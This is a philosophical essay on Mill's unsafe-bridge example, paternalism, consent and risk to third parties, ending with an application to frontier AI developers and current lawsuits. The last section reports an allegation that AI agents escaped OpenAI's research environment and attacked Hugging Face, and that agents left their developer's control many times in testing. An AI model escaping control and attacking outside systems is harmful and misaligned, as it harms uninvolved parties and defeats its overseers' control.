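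Arneson thinks soft paternalists put far too much weight on the threshold of voluntariness and have to defend it against opponents on both sides. Hard paternalists ask why a disastrous choice deserves protection merely because it just meets the threshold. Hard antipaternalists ask why an ignorant choice deserves less protection than an informed one if the person is competent and nobody has forced him.

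Feinberg compared a person's authority over his own life to a nation's authority over its territory. Arneson replies that the comparison favours the hard antipaternalists. Nobody thinks the United States may send troops into Mexico because the Mexican government has based its domestic policies on false theories. If sovereignty protects a nation's mistakes, it should protect a person's too, and in Arneson's phrase Feinberg defends only "personal sovereignty lite". The comparison is a weaker objection to stopping someone briefly, though, because there is usually time to warn a government before it acts, while a walker may fall into the river before anyone can warn him.

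Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, uses a case of suicide to question a sharp threshold of voluntariness. Suppose the reason to save a woman's life is much stronger than the reason to respect her liberty. If her choice falls just short of the threshold, we should clearly stop her. If she then learns one more small fact that makes her choice voluntary enough, the value of saving her no longer counts, and stopping her is clearly wrong. Grill finds it hard to believe that such a small change could make such a large difference. He suggests that antipaternalists could give a person's own good gradually less weight as her choice becomes more voluntary, though he would prefer them to give up antipaternalism.

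The gradual version seems better, and under it the onlooker may still stop the walker. A man who has heard nothing about the rotten planks is well below any plausible threshold, and holding him for half a minute is such a small imposition that a modest suspicion justifies it. The threshold matters much more when someone partly understands his situation and others want to hold him for a month.

### People who should have known

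Mill's walker seems blameless, but suppose he had passed a large warning sign and not bothered to read it. If his ignorance still counts as a defect, so does much ordinary carelessness, and people may interfere with smokers who have never read the packet. If it doesn't count because it is his own fault, the onlooker must let him walk to his death even though a brief warning would have saved him.

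The best reply is that someone can be to blame for not knowing about a danger without having accepted it. The man who ignored the sign was careless, but he never decided that the crossing was worth a one-in-five chance of falling. Perhaps he should pay for his own rescue if he falls, but that is no reason to keep quiet about the bridge. This reply also permits little interference with the smoker. Once he has noticed a warning, he is no longer ignorant of the danger, and a soft paternalist has no case for taking his cigarettes away.

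The case is harder when a man sees the sign, guesses that it is bad news, and chooses not to read it because he is in a hurry. He has accepted some risk, though perhaps not one this large. The onlooker is probably justified in stopping him long enough to say that the danger is worse than he thinks. If the man answers that he doesn't want to hear any more, holding him there to listen begins to look like hard paternalism.

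The philosopher Jason Hanna doubts that ignorance should matter so much. According to Andrew I. Cohen's review of Hanna's 2018 book, *In Our Best Interest*, Hanna thinks a person's own interests are always a valid reason to interfere with him. Hanna criticises Feinberg's view that the law may not make motorcyclists wear helmets, but may make them take a safety course before they decide. If the course is meant to serve the riders' interests against their wishes, Hanna argues, then paternalism is not specially wrong. Otherwise, the course violates their freedom to decide how much to learn before choosing.

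This is a good argument against the course but a weaker one against stopping the walker, because riders have to attend even if they already understand the risks, whereas a walker who understands them can say so and cross. If the law let riders skip the course by passing a five-minute test, it would be much more like stopping the walker.

Cohen agrees that Hanna would be right if all that mattered were how well people's interests are served. But he thinks a person can reasonably want to run her own life and be free to fail, and can object to unwanted help even when it would work. This gives soft paternalists a reason to treat informed and uninformed people differently. A walker who has never heard the odds has not yet had the chance to use this freedom, as an informed walker does when he steps onto the bridge.

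### Whether it is paternalism at all

Feinberg thought "soft paternalism" an unfortunate name because the interference it allows does not restrict voluntary conduct. He preferred to call himself a soft antipaternalist. Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, also makes the bridge look less like an exception to Mill's rule. He argues that Mill should have allowed intervention only to prevent nonconsensual harm, no matter who suffers it. An uninformed walker has not consented to fall, so on this principle the onlooker may protect him for much the same reason that he may protect a robbery victim.

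Under the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition, however, stopping the walker is plainly paternalism. The onlooker interferes with the walker's liberty without his consent and only for his own good. Grill writes in his encyclopedia article that whether it counts as paternalism depends on which definition one prefers.

The word is not very important, but some of the reasons for dropping it are dangerous. One is that stopping the walker doesn't count as interference because he would have consented if he had known the bridge was unsafe. Grill points out that one could say this whenever someone fails to foresee all the consequences of what he does, and that it would permit far more interference than Mill would have accepted.

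Arneson also thinks Feinberg exaggerates when he says that nonvoluntary choices are foreign to the people who make them. Some people are impetuous and like being that way. If such a man decides on the spur of the moment to race his car along a winding road in fog, his choice may not be voluntary enough, but it is very much in character. If a friend takes his keys, he may protest that it is his life. The friend may still be right to take them, but it would be odd to tell the man that the choice was not his own.

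### Whether a person's own good should count

Normally we weigh reasons against each other, and the weaker one still counts for something. But under Feinberg's principle, once a person's choice is voluntary enough, the harm it will do him is no reason at all for the law to stop him. Grill calls this "invalidation" and spends most of his 2010 article attacking it.

In Grill's version of Mill's example, the walker is calm, intelligent and wants to live. She knows as much about the general condition of the bridge as the onlooker does, but she has thought less carefully about whether it will hold and reached the wrong conclusion. Her choice is highly voluntary by ordinary standards. Grill thinks that we should obviously stop her, and that a principle that implies we shouldn't must be wrong.

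Feinberg can reply that the walker's choice must be extremely voluntary because she might die, and that a mistake about whether the bridge will hold is enough to disqualify it. Grill accepts that this reply is reasonable. But it indirectly brings the walker's own good back into the argument, since the size of the harm now helps determine whether her choice counts as voluntary.

Grill also thinks Feinberg's view has absurd results. He compares a carefully planned suicide with a game of Russian roulette among five people. The suicide is five times as risky, so on Feinberg's view we should accept a much less voluntary choice to play roulette than to commit suicide. Grill thinks we should instead consider what kind of liberty is at stake and how much it is worth.

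A soft paternalist can also say that the onlooker should stop Grill's walker briefly and show her the mistake. She will probably see it and turn back. But suppose she follows the reasoning, still thinks the bridge will hold, and steps forward again. She may be wrong about a fact, but the onlooker has nothing left to tell her. If a main beam has visibly snapped, her confidence suggests that she hasn't understood. But if two competent engineers disagree about an old bridge, an onlooker who sides with one cannot simply call the other uninformed, and if he holds the walker until she agrees, he may never release her.

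Arneson also objects on grounds of fairness. Some people are good at choosing, and others are bad at it through no fault of their own. Bad choosers would gain most from sensible paternalistic laws, and they already tend to have worse lives. He therefore suggests that antipaternalism looks like "an ideology of the good choosers". This is a serious reason not to make Feinberg's rule absolute, but a weaker reason to give officials more power, because officials may judge people to be bad choosers simply for wanting different things.

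Grill's argument is about the principle, and he grants that there are often practical reasons to disregard what would be good for someone, such as poor information or the risk of a mistake. He could therefore accept a working rule of letting informed walkers cross, as long as nobody treated it as absolute.

In another of his examples, a performer who fully understands the danger is about to attempt a stunt that also puts a passer-by at slight risk. Neither risk alone justifies stopping the stunt, but together they do. Feinberg has to ignore the risk to the performer, so the stunt goes ahead. Grill finds this perverse, especially since the performer may agree with us about the value of his own health and disagree only about the passer-by's. A soft paternalist can reasonably accept the result, because the performer's risk to himself does not increase the danger to the passer-by, which is too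 small to justify stopping the stunt.

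## Risk to oneself and risk to people who have not agreed to it

The passer-by in Grill's stunt example is a third party, meaning a person who faces a risk she neither took nor agreed to. If the danger to her were serious, someone could stop the stunt for her sake without finding any defect in the performer's choice, even if he were calm, competent and better informed than anyone watching.

### What counts as agreeing

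Under Mill's test in the first chapter of *On Liberty*, people may also do things that affect others, if those others give their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". For example, two boxers may hit each other, and a climber may take a friend up a dangerous cliff.

According to Feinberg, one of the essay's primary principles is that harm does not count if the person freely consented to it. On this view, the harm principle does not apply when the person has consented. A boxer with a broken nose is injured but has no complaint that society needs to address.

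Mill does not define his three adjectives. Later in the same chapter he says that adults may join together for any purpose that doesn't harm others, so long as nobody has forced or deceived them. Threats and lies therefore invalidate consent. Silence is a less clear case, because failing to mention a danger is not exactly lying about it. But a passenger who boards a bus assumes that the driver knows of no special reason to fear the next bridge. If the driver knows of one and keeps quiet, he is relying on the passenger's false belief. Mill thought the law could require sellers to label poison, so it would be odd to read him as accepting the driver's silence.

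The passenger agreed to the ordinary risks of a bus ride, but that doesn't cover a large risk she has never heard of. The driver can't agree to it on her behalf, even if he is willing to take it himself.

### The policeman drunk on duty

Mill illustrates the boundary between the two sorts of risk in his fourth chapter. Getting drunk is normally a man's own affair, but "a soldier or a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty". Even if the policeman has drunk no more than his neighbour, he has taken on a job that other people depend on and made himself unfit to do it.

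Mill treats debts and families in the same way. Society may justly punish a man who drinks away the money he needs to support his children, but only for failing the children. He would be just as guilty if he had invested the money prudently and let them go hungry.

Mill's general rule is that "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public takes conduct "out of the province of liberty", even if no one has been harmed yet. A policeman who sleeps in a doorway on duty does wrong even if the night is quiet and no one needs him. The rule also applies when no one could name the possible victims in advance, just as no one knows which householder will call the policeman for help.

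In Mill's bridge example, the walker decides for himself whether to take an uncertain risk. When the risk falls on other people, its uncertainty is no longer a reason to leave the decision to the person imposing it. However well he can judge what the crossing is worth to him, he has no special knowledge of how much they value their lives.

Even so, Mill does not think that "damage, or probability of damage" to others always justifies interference, as his remarks on competitive examinations in *On Liberty* show. In his first chapter he gives two reasons for holding back, that a person may behave better when left to his own discretion and that trying to control him may do more harm than it prevents. In such cases Mill wants the person's own conscience to act as judge, and to be stricter because no one else will hold him to account.

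Some of Mill's other examples show how he would use this authority. He thinks it undeniable in principle that the law may make employers take precautions for workers in dangerous jobs, and treats how far it should go as a practical question. He would also let the law penalise a man convicted of violence while drunk if he is later found drunk again, even if he has not yet hit anybody. The past offence is evidence that this man is dangerous when drunk, so the restriction can apply to him alone.

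### Husbands, wives and the Contagious Diseases Acts

Mill had to apply these ideas to a real law in May 1871, when he gave evidence to the 1870 Royal Commission on the Contagious Diseases Acts. Parliament had passed the first of these Acts in 1864 because venereal disease was weakening the armed forces. McGlynn explains in *John Stuart Mill on Prostitution* that the authorities in certain garrison towns and ports could subject suspected prostitutes to internal medical examinations. If a woman was infected, they could detain her in hospital for up to nine months. The Acts did not apply to her customers.

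The Online Library of Liberty (2016) reproduces the transcript in its edition of Mill's collected works. Mill opposed the Acts, mainly because they took away women's personal liberty. The chairman, William Massey, asked Mill whether the risk of the disease spreading to "innocent wives" and children would change his mind.

Mill said that a man who visits a prostitute "knowingly places himself in the way of" infection, whereas his wife and children do not, and they can catch the disease only through him. If Parliament wanted to protect them, it should therefore "bring motives to bear on the man and not on the woman". Mill proposed that a man who infected his wife should pay heavy damages, and that she should be entitled to a divorce that fully dissolved the marriage. He did not say that the man must have known he was infected.

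So the husband's willingness to run the risk does not count as his wife's consent. She has agreed to marry him, but not to catch a disease that he may be hiding from her, and the children have not agreed to anything. Mill does not mention his book here, but this is just the sort of case in which a wife's consent is not "undeceived".

Mill is much less concerned about the men. He says that when people can avoid infection by not exposing themselves to it, the state does enough by offering them a cure. But he calls infecting an innocent person one of the gravest crimes a man can commit.

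"Knowingly" slightly overstates what the customers knew. A man might know that many prostitutes were infected without knowing whether the woman he visited was, and Mill evidently thought that knowing the general danger was enough. He says less about whether the women had agreed to the risk of catching the disease from their customers. McGlynn says Mill recognised that poverty or other misfortune often led women into prostitution, and if so, their consent was hardly free by his own test.

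Another commissioner, Sir John Pakington, asked whether preventing infection would be better than relying on divorce. Mill admitted that most infected wives would probably not seek a divorce, but he thought that the threat of one, and the law's open condemnation, would still discourage men. He said that any prevention should apply to the men. Police who watched brothels to identify the women could also identify their customers, and the law could require those men to be examined for a time.

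Pakington asked Mill whether he was seriously recommending spying on every man who entered a brothel. Mill replied that he was not, because he did not recommend the Acts and did not want anyone to spy on the women either. He meant only that, if the state did use such methods, it should use them on the people who could carry the disease to someone innocent. According to McGlynn, the all-male commission was incredulous at this evidence.

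When Mill told the commission that government should not provide "securities beforehand against the consequences of immoralities of any kind", he was objecting to measures that make vice safer for people who choose it, and so encourage it. In a letter that McGlynn quotes, he compares the Acts to "supplying stomach pumps for drunkards". His objection does not apply to precautions that protect people who have not chosen the risk, so it does not show that he generally preferred punishing harm to preventing it.

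John Hannah, a clergyman on the commission, asked Mill whether the state might treat the disease as a plague and try to stamp it out for the sake of the innocent. Mill did not rule it out, but said there would have to be "a very good prospect of complete extirpation", which he understood even the Acts' supporters did not expect. He also accepted that public health was the government's business.

Mill's other worry, about the abuse of power, applies much more widely. The police had to act on suspicion, and he thought we should presume that officials will abuse any power that is easy to abuse, even if nobody has caught them doing so yet. So even where innocent people were in danger, he preferred a severe penalty for a man who had infected someone to a broad power over people who might infect others. That preference is reasonable when the guilty man can still pay and the victim can still benefit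 from the money. A penalty is much less reassuring when the harm is death, particularly if the person responsible is likely to die too.

### The objection that every act affects other people

Some of Mill's critics denied that any conduct concerns only the person who engages in it. James Fitzjames Stephen, a lawyer and later a judge, argued against Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873) that separating self-regarding acts from acts that affect others was like separating acts that happen in time from acts that happen in space. The Online Library of Liberty's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* describes Stephen as more than a polemicist and calls his own view "ordered liberty".

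Bosanquet makes the same objection. He says that every act of his "affects both myself and others", and that which effect we treat as essential depends on our mood and on what seems urgent. He quotes Mill's remarks about the drunken policeman and argues that they nearly destroy the liberty Mill wanted to defend. If society may deal with every act that damages someone or seems likely to, the individual is free only in the acts that remain.

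Mill counts only direct effects. In his fourth chapter, he answers the objection that a man who harms himself also injures society. If the man breaks no specific duty to the public and does no perceptible hurt to any other identifiable person, Mill calls the injury to society "merely contingent" and says society can bear it "for the sake of the greater good of human freedom".

Ten defends a distinction of this sort in a chapter published online as The Victorian Web's *The Traditional Interpretation*. He agrees with the critics that almost every act affects someone else, but argues that Mill never meant to deny this. Mill meant to exclude certain kinds of effect, above all the distress people feel merely because they dislike what someone does or think it wrong. Ten uses the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff's example of a devout Calvinist, who may suffer as much from having a Catholic in his community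 as from the theft of his purse. For Mill, even intense suffering of this kind gives the Calvinist no claim against the Catholic.

J. C. Rees suggested that self-regarding acts, in Mill's sense, may affect other people but not their interests, which depend partly on what society recognises as important. C. L. Ten replies that this would allow prevailing opinion to determine how much liberty each person has, when Mill was trying to protect people from prevailing opinion.

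The dispute matters in cases about religion and sex, but it makes little difference when someone puts other people on an unsafe bridge. By any standard, those people have an interest in staying alive, and their objection to drowning is not a matter of taste.

Feinberg's argument about paternalism assumes that people can distinguish self-regarding from other-regarding conduct, at least in some societies and at some times. He counts behaviour as self-regarding if it affects others "only indirectly and remotely, therefore trivially".

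That "therefore" is too quick, because a walker who falls into the river may leave three small children with nobody to support them. This effect is indirect but not trivial. Mill's rule about duties fits the case better. The walker owes his children support, so risking his life for a better view of the hills isn't only his own business. It does not follow that a stranger should drag him back. The same reasoning could justify keeping every parent off every mountain, and a law requiring parents to insure their lives would protect the children while restricting liberty much less.

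The line between risk to oneself and risk to others is blurred, and Bosanquet is right that an official could abuse this by finding some risk to others in almost any act. But the blur doesn't weaken the case for restricting people who impose large risks on others. If no act were purely self-regarding, society would gain authority over the lone walker and keep the authority it already has over a driver with a bus full of passengers.

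### The same bridge with other people in the way

Suppose a bridge has a 1 in 10 chance of collapsing whenever someone crosses it, on foot or in a bus, and a collapse would kill everyone on it and anyone directly underneath. The chance of collapse is the same in every row of this table, but whether the crossing should be stopped depends on who else is there and what they have agreed to.

| Case | Who is in danger | Who knows | Who has agreed | What applies |
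|---|---|---|---|---|
| An informed walker crosses alone | The walker | The walker | The walker | Mill's rule for uncertain danger: let him cross |
| An informed driver has 40 uninformed passengers | The driver and all 40 passengers | The driver | The driver | The harm principle: others may stop the bus |
| The driver tells the passengers, and all but three agree | The driver and all 40 passengers | Everyone on the bus | The driver and 37 passengers | The harm principle, for the sake of the three |
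| An informed walker crosses above a barge | The walker and the barge's crew | The walker | The walker | The harm principle, for the sake of the crew |
| An owner opens the bridge without a sign | Everyone who crosses | The owner | Nobody | The harm principle: the owner must at least warn people |

As before, an onlooker must let go of the lone walker once he has shown that he understands the danger.

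The bus driver understands the danger just as well, but this gives nobody a reason to let him drive on. On average, a crossing like his would kill four passengers, though any particular crossing will kill either none of them or all forty. The requirements of soft paternalism do not apply, because the onlooker is restraining the driver to protect other people. (If the warnings about frontier AI are right, its developers have more in common with this driver than with the walker.)

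The driver may point out that he will be on the bridge too. This is some evidence that he thinks the crossing is worth the risk for him, but not that it is worth the risk for anyone else. He may have an urgent appointment on the other side, or he may simply enjoy danger. If he gets everyone across, he may say that he did no harm, but that does not excuse him, just as a quiet night does not excuse a policeman who slept through it.

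If the driver did not know the bridge was unsafe, he would be much less to blame, which would matter a great deal to a court deciding how to punish him afterwards. But the passengers would be in just as much danger, and the onlooker, with a few seconds to act, would have just as much reason to stop him.

Stopping the bus also interferes with the passengers, who wanted to cross. The onlooker should treat them as he would treat a walker who doesn't know about the danger. He should tell them the bridge is unsafe and let each of them decide whether to stay on the bus or get off.

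Now suppose that the driver explains the danger, and 37 passengers still want to go on. They can accept the risk for themselves but not for the three who refuse, and Mill's test has no exception for majorities. The driver can easily solve this by letting the three off. The driver and the 37 may then cross together, just as the walker may cross alone.

It matters what happens to the three afterwards. If the driver would leave them on a mountain road in a snowstorm, they may say that they have changed their minds, but their consent would not be very free. If the door is jammed and they cannot leave, someone has to lose. The other passengers can take an hour's detour, or the three can face a 1 in 10 chance of a death that they refused to risk. An hour is plainly the smaller loss. But if an avalanche were about to bury the bus, the driver would probably be right to cross despite the three, since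 keeping them where they were would be even more dangerous. (A whole population is harder still to consult, and its members cannot get off.)

The walker above the barge takes the same steps as the lone walker, knows the same facts and accepts the same chance of falling, but his crossing is no longer self-regarding because there are people on the barge below. This is one answer to Stephen and Bosanquet. Mill does not need to list acts that never affect anyone else, because an act can stop being self-regarding when the circumstances change.

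So the onlooker may hold the walker back until the barge has passed, and then has to release him. Keeping the crew safe delays him by perhaps two minutes. An unusually good reason for hurrying counts for something, but he is no longer the only judge of it. A doctor on her way to a dying patient may decide for herself whether to risk her own life on the planks. Whether she may also risk the crew's lives depends on how likely she is to save the patient and on whether she can shout to the crew to move, and she has to be able to defend her answer to other people.

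Suppose everybody on the river has heard that the bridge is unsafe. The crew know this, but they still haven't agreed to let anyone bring the bridge down on them. They might pass under it only because there is no other way to the port. The lone walker both knows and agrees, which makes it easy to overlook the difference between the two. Telling people about a risk gives them a chance to accept or avoid it, but telling people who cannot avoid it is not the same as getting their consent.

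### The owner and the willing customer

The owner who opens the bridge without a warning sign doesn't have to cross it himself. If people cross one at a time, the bridge is more likely than not to collapse by the seventh crossing, and he knows this while they do not. Stopping him is not paternalism, because the danger is to other people, who have accepted only the risk of an ordinary bridge.

The mildest remedy is to make the owner disclose the danger, a requirement Mill accepts for sellers of poison. A notice saying "Cross at your own risk" would hardly be enough, since a visitor could take it for a formality. The owner knows that one crossing in ten ends in a collapse, and the sign should include that figure.

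Once he puts up a clear sign, the case changes. Suppose that some adults read it, understand it and still pay to cross because they enjoy the thrill. If the state now closes the bridge for their own good, it is practising impure paternalism, which means restricting one group to protect another group from risks that the second group accepts. (In pure paternalism, the state restricts only the people it wants to protect, as when it forbids people to swim without a lifeguard.)

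The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea by comparing cigarette makers with factories that pollute the air. Smokers who know the risks have consented to them, so a ban on making cigarettes protects smokers from their own choices, even though it looks like a simple use of the harm principle to stop manufacturers from harming others. People who breathe polluted air have not consented. The bridge owner is therefore like the polluter if he puts up no sign, and becomes like the cigarette maker if he puts one up and has willing customers.

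Mill would object to closing the bridge to these customers mainly because it would restrict their liberty, which is also his objection to laws that keep buyers from getting poison. But he is less certain about people who make a living from other people's risky choices. In his fifth chapter he asks whether the law should tolerate gambling but forbid running a gambling house. He finds "considerable force" in the arguments for forbidding it, but does not decide whether they justify punishing the keeper but not the gambler.

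Mill is a little firmer on the sale of alcohol. He opposes prohibition, but says that the dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness is "a real evil" that justifies the state in imposing restrictions and requiring guarantees. A bridge owner who charged a toll and advertised the thrill might have to accept similar controls, though these would fall well short of closing the bridge.

One way to recognise impure paternalism is to ask whether the restriction would still have a purpose if everyone in danger were a willing and informed adult. A rule requiring a warning sign would have none, because everyone would already know about the danger. A rule closing the bridge even to informed thrill-seekers would still have a purpose, but only a paternalistic one.

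Real bridges are seldom used only by adults who can read the warning and decide for themselves. Small children cannot read the sign, and a bus driver may read it while his passengers are asleep. The owner might say that the driver is then responsible for the passengers' safety. He could even cite Mill's evidence on the Contagious Diseases Acts, since Mill thought the law should act on husbands because wives caught the disease only through them. But the Acts subjected other women to forced examinations and months in hospital, and those women's part in spreading the disease was a poor reason for doing so. The owner would only have to put up a barrier that keeps buses out and lets pedestrians through. It would protect passengers who have agreed to nothing and leave informed walkers free to cross.

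### Ordinary driving

A sober and careful motorist also puts other people at risk without their consent. He cannot ask every pedestrian on his route, and if each of them had a veto, he could never drive. If lack of consent were enough to justify a ban, the law would have to forbid nearly all driving, as well as flights over houses.

People tolerate driving because the chance that any one journey will kill a pedestrian is tiny, and because licences, speed limits and laws against drunken driving help keep it small. Most pedestrians also benefit from the roads, if only when they need an ambulance. These reasons do not justify the bus driver at the bridge in taking a 1 in 10 chance of killing forty people, especially when he could tell them about the risk or go another way. If the chance of collapse were 1 in 100 million, nobody would expect him to stop and ask for their consent.

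## Applying the bridge to frontier AI developers

A company that trains frontier AI also puts people at risk without asking them. It is like the careful motorist or the bus driver, depending on how large the risk is, and not much like the walker. Someone who wants to stop AI companies may still want to cite the onlooker who grabs the walker. Someone who wants to leave the companies alone may prefer Mill's next sentence, where he says the onlooker should warn a person about an uncertain danger and then let him decide. Nobody seems to have published a case for restricting AI that rests on the bridge, so the arguments tested here are reconstructions that no particular author is committed to.

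### The walker and the developer compared

| | Mill's walker | A frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in danger | The walker | Mostly other people, and perhaps the developer too |
| Who knows about it | The onlooker, but not the walker | The developer, its critics and much of the public |
| Who has agreed to it | Nobody | At most the developer |
| How likely the harm is | Certain, or very nearly | Experts disagree widely |
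| Whether there is time for a warning | No | Yes, and developers have had many |
| How long the restraint lasts | Seconds or minutes | Months, years or indefinitely |

People outside the companies have already suffered some harm, though nothing close to a catastrophe. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face contacted it. Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

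It is much harder to say how likely a catastrophe is. Somebody had inspected Mill's bridge and could point to the rotten planks, but nobody can inspect a future AI model that way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This is one man's guess about AI as a whole, and we can't infer from it how dangerous any particular model is or how many of the bad futures he has in mind would kill people.

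An AI emergency could still leave no time for a warning. During the July attack, anyone able to disconnect the agents could reasonably have done so first and called OpenAI afterwards. But defending against an attack in progress is closer to Mill's remarks on crime than to his bridge example. The attack would also have justified disconnecting only those agents, not closing the company.

The restraints now proposed for AI companies would last far longer than the onlooker's grip. On November 12, 2026, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from further developing products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida has made a narrower request, asking a judge to bar OpenAI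 from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

The onlooker has to let go of the walker once the walker understands the danger. Under that rule, restrictions on AI developers would end immediately, because the developers already understand the alleged danger. Restricting them for longer requires a different end condition, such as evidence that the danger to other people has become small enough.

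### Developers who have heard the warning

The simplest argument from the bridge to a restriction on AI goes like this:

1. An onlooker may use force to stop a person who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge.
2. Frontier developers are about to do something at least as dangerous.
3. Therefore, others may use force to stop frontier developers.

The first premise is flawed because it leaves out Mill's condition that there be no time to warn the walker. If the danger is uncertain, Mill would let the walker cross once he has heard and understood the warning.

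AI developers have heard the warning many times, and their leaders have repeated it. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits quote several of these leaders. Besides Amodei's estimate, the plaintiffs cite a document that Anthropic filed in November 2026 to sell shares to the public, in which the company said that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the risk. They also cite a Google DeepMind paper, reported in 2025, on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has mentioned the need to ensure that "humanity maintains control over superintelligence". Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction".

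In 2015 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, said that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and added that in the meantime there would be great companies.

These statements are weak evidence of how large the danger is. The plaintiffs chose them to help their case, and Altman made his before anything like today's models existed. A company selling shares has legal reasons to mention everything that might go wrong, and Zuckerberg was listing concerns rather than predicting a disaster. But the statements can still be good evidence that the speakers knew about the danger. A man who has publicly put the chance of a terrible outcome at 1 in 4 cannot be like someone who walks towards a bridge believing it is safe.

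This makes the bridge an awkward example for critics of AI companies. The quotations they collect to show that the danger is real also show that the developers already know about it. The nonprofits avoid this problem because their complaint is about harm to other people, not harm to Amodei or Musk. They accuse the companies of unfair business practices that create a public nuisance.

Mill allows force against a person in "some state of excitement or absorption" that keeps him from thinking properly, but this exception does not seem to rescue the argument. A company racing its rivals may look a little like such a person, but Mill was describing a passing state in which a person cannot take in a warning. Company leaders have had years to think about this one, and whatever is wrong with their decisions, they can evidently reflect on the danger. Swenson notes that some of them have called for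 slower development, and OpenAI told reporters after Florida's request that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

Competition may still push a company to go faster than it would like. If all the companies would prefer to slow down together, a rule that binds all of them might give each what it wants. That would be a good reason for the rule, but it would depend on the companies' wishes, not their ignorance. The reason wouldn't apply to a company that preferred to keep racing.

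The argument does work when a developer has missed a particular fact. According to Bonta, OpenAI did not know for days that its agents were attacking another company. In that respect, OpenAI was like the climber who has not noticed the cut in her rope, and anyone who knew about the attack would have been right to interrupt it. Once Hugging Face had told OpenAI, this justification no longer applied, and any further restriction had to be justified by the danger to Hugging Face and others.

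### Developers who do not want a catastrophe

A second argument borrows Mill's claim that seizing the walker takes away no real liberty:

1. Liberty consists in doing what one desires.
2. No frontier developer desires a catastrophe.
3. Therefore, preventing developers from doing something that might cause a catastrophe takes away none of their liberty.

The second premise is surely true of nearly everyone at these companies. But the mountaineer who knows the risks does not desire to fall either, and a ranger who sends her home still prevents her from making a climb she wants to make.

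The argument leaves out what a developer would lose by being stopped. A developer who agrees with Amodei's estimate thinks AI has a three in four chance of going well. An order to stop would protect him from the bad outcome, but if it worked, it would also deprive him of the good one, along with the money and the satisfaction of discovery he hoped for in the meantime. He wants these things, even if he is wrong to accept such a risk for them.

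The same reasoning would justify nearly any restriction on dangerous work. No airline wants a crash and no surgeon wants to lose a patient, so on this view officials could ground every flight and close every operating theatre without taking away anyone's liberty.

If the next model were practically certain to kill everyone and its developers did not know, stopping them would take away almost nothing they cared about, as with the walker on a bridge that is certain to collapse. But nobody would then need to discuss the developers' desires, because the danger to the other eight billion people would be reason enough to stop them.

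Mill doesn't need this argument to restrict a company. He regards selling as a social act, so society may regulate a developer's sale of access to a model. It would be hard for a company to argue after July that training and testing a model in private is more like a man drinking at home, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some safeguards while it experiments.

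There is also a practical reason to admit that a restriction takes something away from developers. Someone who thinks an order takes nothing from them has no reason to keep it short or narrow. The loss may be worth imposing, but only someone who takes it into account can tell whether a milder rule would be enough.

### Why a warning may not be enough

Developers can also try to use Mill in their own defence:

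1. When harm is possible but not certain, only the person taking the risk can judge whether it is worth taking.
2. An AI catastrophe is possible but not certain.
3. Therefore, others may warn frontier developers but may not stop them.

This argument fits Mill's words better, since he says that only the person himself can judge whether his motive justifies an uncertain risk. The defender of AI companies can also point out that Mill usually distrusted officials who thought they knew best.

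But Mill says this about a walker whose own life is at risk. A developer may know best what a new model is worth to the company, but that does not mean it knows what a stranger's life is worth to the stranger, or has any right to risk it.

A developer may well understand its model better than any official does, just as the bus driver may know more about the bridge than his passengers do. That is a good reason to listen to the developer about how the model works and which precautions would help, but not to let it decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

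If uncertainty alone ruled out force, society could hardly regulate any dangerous business. A manufacturer who stored explosives beside a school could say that an explosion was only possible, so parents should do no more than try to persuade him to move them. Mill's example of a policeman who is drunk on duty raises the same problem, since he could offer the same excuse on a quiet night.

Uncertainty still affects what society should do. A smaller chance of harm justifies a smaller burden, and a tiny enough chance may justify none. But people other than the developer have to weigh that chance.

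A developer might more convincingly reply that it is taking the risk for everyone's benefit. AI may cure diseases, and a sick person who dies waiting for a cure is harmed too. The developer is then like the doctor who has to cross above the barge to reach a patient. Its reason counts and may even be strong enough to justify the risk, but the developer, like the doctor, has to defend that reason to other people.

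### The developer who thinks the danger is exaggerated

Not every developer agrees with Amodei. Some of them may have read the warnings carefully and concluded that their critics are wrong.

Such a developer knows what people allege but does not believe it. Even if the critics are right, and he has a false belief about a matter of life and death, that alone does not make him uninformed in the sense that would justify stopping him at the bridge. Otherwise, anyone who disagreed with the person stopping him would count as uninformed. To show that a developer is ignorant in the relevant way, a critic has to name something he has missed, such as a test result he has not seen. If he has seen the same results and drawn a different conclusion, he and the critic are like two engineers who disagree about an old bridge, where the one who trusts it may walk across it alone.

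Someone crossing the bridge may not take a busload of people with him just because he honestly believes it is safe. But the onlooker may also be wrong, and forty people may miss their appointments because he mistook a crack in the paint for damage to the bridge. When the danger is to others, neither of them should get to decide merely because he is confident. Both should have to show their evidence to someone with less at stake. This is especially important for AI companies, which have a great deal of money at stake in the belief that their models are safe.

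Sometimes a developer's own risk estimate is enough to make the case for restricting its project. Suppose critics put the chance that a project will kill everyone on Earth at 1 in 10, and the developer puts it at 1 in 10,000. With about eight billion people alive, the developer's figure still means 800,000 expected deaths. Even a chance of 1 in 100 million, which would be negligible for a bus, means 80. People disagree about how far to trust this kind of calculation when nobody can measure the probabilities. But the calculation shows that "very unlikely" is less reassuring when the possible loss is so large.

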